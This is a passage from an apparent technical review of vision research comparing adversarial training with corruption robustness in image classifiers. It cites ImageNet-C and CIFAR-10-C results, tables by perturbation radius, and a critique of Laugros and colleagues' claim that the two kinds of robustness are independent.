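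Rusak and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks that other groups had released, and found them less accurate on ImageNet-C than networks trained in the ordinary way. A ResNet-50 reached 29.1% accuracy, compared with 39.2% after ordinary training, and a ResNet-152 reached 35.0%, compared with 45.0%. Accuracy fell most on the fog and contrast corruptions.

Much of this loss was already present on clean images, where the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was 60.5% accurate, compared with 75.2% for the ordinary network in the same test. Corruption lowered its accuracy by 31 points and the ordinary network's by 36, so each kept about half of its clean accuracy (48% and 52% respectively). Adversarial training had mainly made the network worse at recognizing photographs in general, though that matters just as much to its users.

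Rusak and colleagues also tested an AlexNet trained against universal perturbations, each of which fools a network when added to almost any image. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 21.1% to 22.2%. The gain came entirely from the noise corruptions, where accuracy rose from about 10% to 19%, while accuracy on the other corruptions fell from 23.9% to 23.1%.

Kang and colleagues found that adversarial training on a 100-class subset of ImageNet improved robustness to elastic distortion and JPEG compression, while Rusak and colleagues saw slight declines on both. The contradiction is only apparent, because the two studies used the same names for different tests. As Kireev and colleagues point out, Kang and colleagues searched for the distortions that harmed each network most. ImageNet-C, which Rusak and colleagues used, draws its distortions without reference to the network.

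### The role of the radius

Kireev and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the perturbation radius used in adversarial training. Earlier researchers had mostly tested released networks, whose developers had chosen the radius to resist attacks. Kireev and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a range of radii. Ordinary training gave 74.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training gave 82.7% with an l-infinity radius of 1/255, one step on the 0–255 pixel scale, but 73.8% with the usual 8/255.

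Results with the l2 norm follow the same curve, but they differ greatly between corruptions.

| Corruption | ε = 0 (ordinary) | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 62.7% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 86.0% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| Frost | 80.6% | 84.4% | 86.9% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
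| Brightness | 93.3% | 93.2% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| Average of 15 types | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

Average accuracy on corrupted images peaks at an l2 radius of 0.1, a fifth of the usual value. Kireev and colleagues explain the peak as a balance between robustness and accuracy. A larger radius helps the network withstand larger perturbations but lowers clean accuracy, which eventually lowers accuracy on corrupted images too. The best radius depends on the corruption. It is 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise, while accuracy on fog and contrast falls even at 0.01.

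Such small perturbations prepare a network for much larger corruptions, whose average l2 sizes range from 1.6 for defocus blur to 9.8 for frost. The flat-wall picture from the previous section gives a possible reason. If the wall is 0.1 away from a photograph, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 causes an error about 16% of the time. If training moves the wall to 0.2, the error rate drops to about 2%, although the noise is still more than 25 times as long as that distance. Kireev and colleagues suggest that a similar mechanism operates for other corruptions, but they did not test this directly.

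Unlike Gaussian augmentation, adversarial training also avoids overfitting to noise strength. Adding clean images to each batch helps greatly with Gaussian noise, but it didn't help with adversarial training.

The radius does not fully explain these results. Ford and colleagues also used 8/255, but their network gained 4.6 points, while the ResNet-18 lost almost one. Their network was larger, their training settings differed, and two of their 15 corruption types were nonstandard. Size alone does not change the main result, since a Wide ResNet of the same design improved from 75.6% to 84.8% when Kireev and colleagues chose the l-infinity radius to suit corruptions.

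On ImageNet-100, choosing the best radius raised accuracy on corrupted images only slightly, from 47.5% to 47.7% with the l-infinity norm and to 48.4% with l2. The l2 network did slightly worse than the ordinary one at the mildest severity level (70.1% against 70.9%) and better at the strongest (27.9% against 25.4%). A small radius can probably prevent most of the harm that Rusak and colleagues saw on ImageNet, but it hardly improves accuracy.

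Adversarial training also had uneven effects on calibration. On CIFAR-10-C, l2 adversarial training lowered the expected calibration error from 16.6% to 10.5%. On the corrupted ImageNet-100 images, l2 training lowered the error from 10.0% to 9.4%, but l-infinity training raised it to 12.4%.

### Other forms of adversarial training

Training on adversarial images does not have to reduce accuracy on fog. Kireev and colleagues also tested AdvProp, which trains on both clean and adversarial images but gives each kind its own batch normalization layers, and uses only the clean-image layers after training. On CIFAR-10-C, the AdvProp network scored 88.2% on fog, compared with 88.5% for the ordinary network, and averaged 82.9% across corruptions. It still lost about eight points on contrast, and it gained less on noise than l2 adversarial training did.

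Kireev and colleagues also developed relaxed LPIPS adversarial training. LPIPS measures how different two images look by comparing the values they produce inside a neural network instead of their pixels. The method perturbs the image and the outputs of several internal layers together. It reached 84.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 48.8% on corrupted ImageNet-100 images, a little better than l2 adversarial training on both.

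Combining adversarial training with data augmentation worked better than either alone. It raised the accuracy of a full AugMix network from 88.6% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10-C and from 59.3% to 61.1% on ImageNet-100. With DeepAugment, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 85.3% to 87.8%. Adversarial training evidently adds something that these augmentations lack. But for a developer interested only in corruptions, AugMix by itself is the better starting point, since it improves accuracy far more than adversarial training does on both datasets.

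### Corruption-trained networks under attack

Ford and colleagues measured the effect in the other direction on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and report that Gaussian augmentation moderately improves adversarial robustness. On CIFAR-10, both Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training increased the amount of noise a network could tolerate and the distance from an image to the nearest error. Gaussian augmentation increased noise tolerance more than adversarial training did, but increased the distance less.

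Rusak and colleagues give figures for ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, using standard attacks with a very small radius.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under l2 attack, ε = 0.12 | Under l-infinity attack, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.3% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Learned noise | 75.7% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial | 60.5% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

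Training on noise improves accuracy under attack by 8 to 10 points without lowering clean accuracy. However, the noise-trained network still misclassifies most images under an attack with an l-infinity radius of 0.001, which is only a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale. The adversarially trained network loses just two points under the same attack. Noise training is therefore a poor substitute for adversarial training when an attack is likely.

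The learned-noise network also shows that much better noise tolerance can bring little additional adversarial robustness. It tolerates nearly twice as much Gaussian noise as the network trained on Gaussian noise, but its accuracy under adversarial attack was only about one percentage point higher. If its decision boundaries were flat, its nearest errors should also have been about twice as far from the input.

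Gaussian noise is a favourable case, because the mathematical argument applies to it. Attack tests on networks trained with AugMix or DeepAugment would be more informative, since neither method trains on simple noise. Kireev and colleagues combined these methods with adversarial training, but they tested the combinations only on corruptions. Their attack tests covered only ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The closest evidence comes from a network trained on ten varied kinds of image change.

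### The claim of independence

In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) trained that network and concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. They used five broad classes of ImageNet photographs (birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish), with 10,000 images each. Most of their published results come from ResNet-18 networks, and they report reaching the same conclusions with ResNet-50.

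The study began with 17 kinds of image change found in industrial uses such as surveillance and production lines. It dropped JPEG compression and coarse rounding of colours, which barely affected an ordinary network. Training on any one of three noise types made a network robust to all three, so the study kept only Gaussian noise. It reduced four kinds of blur to one for the same reason. The final ten were noise, periodic interference, partial obstruction, blur, low contrast, brightness, colour changes, shifts, rotations and upside-down flips.

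They scored each network by

robustness score = accuracy on changed images / accuracy on clean images

so a score of 1 means that the change does no harm. They then compared an ordinary network, a "fully augmented" one trained on all ten changes, and four networks trained on different adversarial attacks.

The fully augmented network averaged 0.97 on the ten changes, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary network. Against attacks that used the network's own gradients, it scored between 0.01 and 0.08, about the same as the ordinary network's 0.00 to 0.07, while the adversarially trained networks scored between 0.27 and 0.89. The four adversarially trained networks averaged 0.84 or 0.85 on the ten changes, no better than the ordinary network. Laugros and colleagues concluded from these results that corruption robustness and adversarial robustness are independent.

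Their own scores for the separate changes contradict this. The table compares the ordinary network with the one trained on projected gradient descent.

| Image change | Ordinary | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Periodic interference | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Colour | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Shift | 0.89 | 0.81 |
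| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Average of all ten | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Adversarial training raises some of these scores considerably and lowers others, and the changes happen to cancel out. If corruption robustness and adversarial robustness were independent, each score would stay roughly where it was. The other three adversarially trained networks have the same pattern, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The pattern also matches Ford and colleagues' results on noise and contrast, which come from a different dataset and network.

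Whether the average is near zero depends on which changes it includes. ImageNet-C contains three types of noise and four of blur, but Laugros and colleagues kept only one of each. If their noise score counted three times and their blur score four times, alongside contrast and brightness, the ordinary network would average 0.82 and the adversarially trained one 0.91, which would suggest that adversarial training helps with corruptions. Laugros and colleagues sensibly removed duplicates, but no choice of ten changes can establish that corruption robustness and adversarial robustness are independent in general.

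During training, Laugros and colleagues sampled attack strengths equivalent to 1.3 to 13 steps on the 0–255 scale, so even the weakest attack exceeded the radius that worked best for corruptions on CIFAR-10. Training with smaller perturbations might have given a better average.

Laugros and colleagues have stronger evidence that corruption training does not protect against attacks, but their attacks that used the network's own gradients were too powerful to reveal a modest benefit. An ordinary network scored almost zero against them, and a slightly more robust one would have too. Rusak and colleagues found their 10-point gain with an attack 5 to 50 times smaller. Laugros and colleagues also tried perturbations computed on a different network, which left more room for improvement, and the fully augmented network still did no better than the ordinary one (0.67 to 0.95, against 0.68 to 0.95).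 Broad corruption training therefore gives little or no protection against attacks of the usual size.

### Having one without the other

The fully augmented network withstood all ten image changes almost perfectly but failed nearly every time under adversarial attack, so a network can be robust to the corruptions it trained on without being adversarially robust.

Whether adversarial robustness implies corruption robustness depends on the corruption and the norm. By definition, if no perturbation within the usual l2 radius of 0.5 makes a network misclassify an image, no corruption smaller than 0.5 will either. But of the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity in CIFAR-10-C, only the mildest defocus blur has an average l2 size below 0.5. For the other 74, robustness within that radius does not guarantee robustness to a corruption of average size.

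Low error in Gaussian noise is close to a requirement for robustness in the l2 norm, by the half-space argument. The requirement does not extend to every norm, since the digit classifier that resisted l-infinity attacks failed in noise. That classifier still scored 93.2% on randomly warped digits when Ford and colleagues tested it, compared with 89.5% for an ordinary network. Nothing suggests that adversarial robustness requires low error on fog or contrast changes, since adversarially trained networks typically do worse than ordinary ones on both.

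Ford and colleagues argue that a network which fails on corrupted images cannot be secure. This is right if the attacker can choose the kind of change. Someone trying to get a banned photograph past a filter can add noise or lower the contrast until it works, and has no reason to keep each pixel within 8/255 of its original value. Corruption robustness is then part of security by definition, but a network with a high adversarial robustness score may still lack it.

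### Noise as a check on defences

A more modest use of accuracy in noise is to test whether a claimed defence works. Some defences make the gradients that attacks follow useless without moving the errors any farther from the original input. The attack then fails, and the network looks robust until someone tries a different attack. Adding random noise requires no gradients, so hiding them does not help a defence pass this test.

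Ford and colleagues applied the test to several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective. The defences included compressing the image as a JPEG, reducing its number of colours, moving pixels about, smoothing, removing perturbations with a second network, and resizing the image at random. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. For comparison, Ford and colleagues also tested a network trained on noise, which did improve. The developers could therefore have found a warning sign before publication by measuring accuracy in noise.

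Failing the noise test is a reason to suspect a defence, but it does not prove that the defence is weak. The digit classifier would have failed the test despite its l-infinity robustness. A defence can also do well on corruptions and offer no protection against adversarial attacks. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing improved corruption robustness on Tiny ImageNet-C, a version of the benchmark with small images. But as Rusak and colleagues note, Engstrom and colleagues later found that this method does not increase adversarial robustness. The noise test can therefore supplement strong attacks but not replace them.

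### Correlations across models

Large comparisons seldom examine corruption robustness and adversarial robustness together. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) criticizes existing benchmarks for this and introduces ARES-Bench to evaluate robustness more broadly. Croce and colleagues collected more than 120 evaluations for RobustBench, but they rank networks separately for attacks and for corruptions. Weak attacks overestimate adversarial robustness, so any correlation based on developers' own attack results would also include those overestimates.

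A single correlation between corruption robustness and adversarial robustness would depend heavily on which networks it included. Rusak and colleagues attacked four ResNet-50 networks. Three of them, with ordinary, Gaussian-noise and learned-noise training, have nearly the same clean accuracy. They rank in the same order on ImageNet-C as under the l2 attack, with learned noise first and ordinary training last. The fourth, which was adversarially trained, scores lowest on corruptions and highest under attack, and including it changes the correlation from positive to about −0.4. Four networks are far too few to estimate a general relationship, but they show how a collection with many adversarially trained networks could produce a correlation of the opposite sign to one with none.

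Kireev and colleagues trained nine networks with l2 radii from 0 to 1. The radius is a rough proxy for adversarial robustness, because a network trained with a larger radius generally withstands larger attacks. The table gives the rank correlation, by corruption type, between the radius and accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, calculated from their results. A value of −1 means that accuracy falls with every increase in radius.

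| Corruption | Rank correlation with training radius |
|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.83 |
| Glass blur | 0.82 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.70 |
| Motion blur | 0.08 |
| Brightness | −1.00 |
| Fog | −1.00 |
| Contrast | −1.00 |
| Average of 15 types | 0.03 |

The average accuracy has almost no correlation with the radius, even though accuracy on individual corruptions correlates strongly with it, positively for some and negatively for others. Part of the negative correlation must come from the fall in clean accuracy across the nine networks as the radius grows, but that fall cannot explain why accuracy drops by 34 points on fog and only 14 on brightness. For these networks, higher accuracy on noise is some evidence of greater adversarial robustness, higher accuracy on fog is evidence of less, and the benchmark average gives almost no information about it.

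The perturbation radius also affects how adversarial training changes robustness to other kinds of distribution shift. Some networks rely on misleading cues, such as a background that usually appears with a certain object. Earlier work found that adversarial training can make these networks less robust when the cues change, but *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) finds counterexamples with smaller perturbations.
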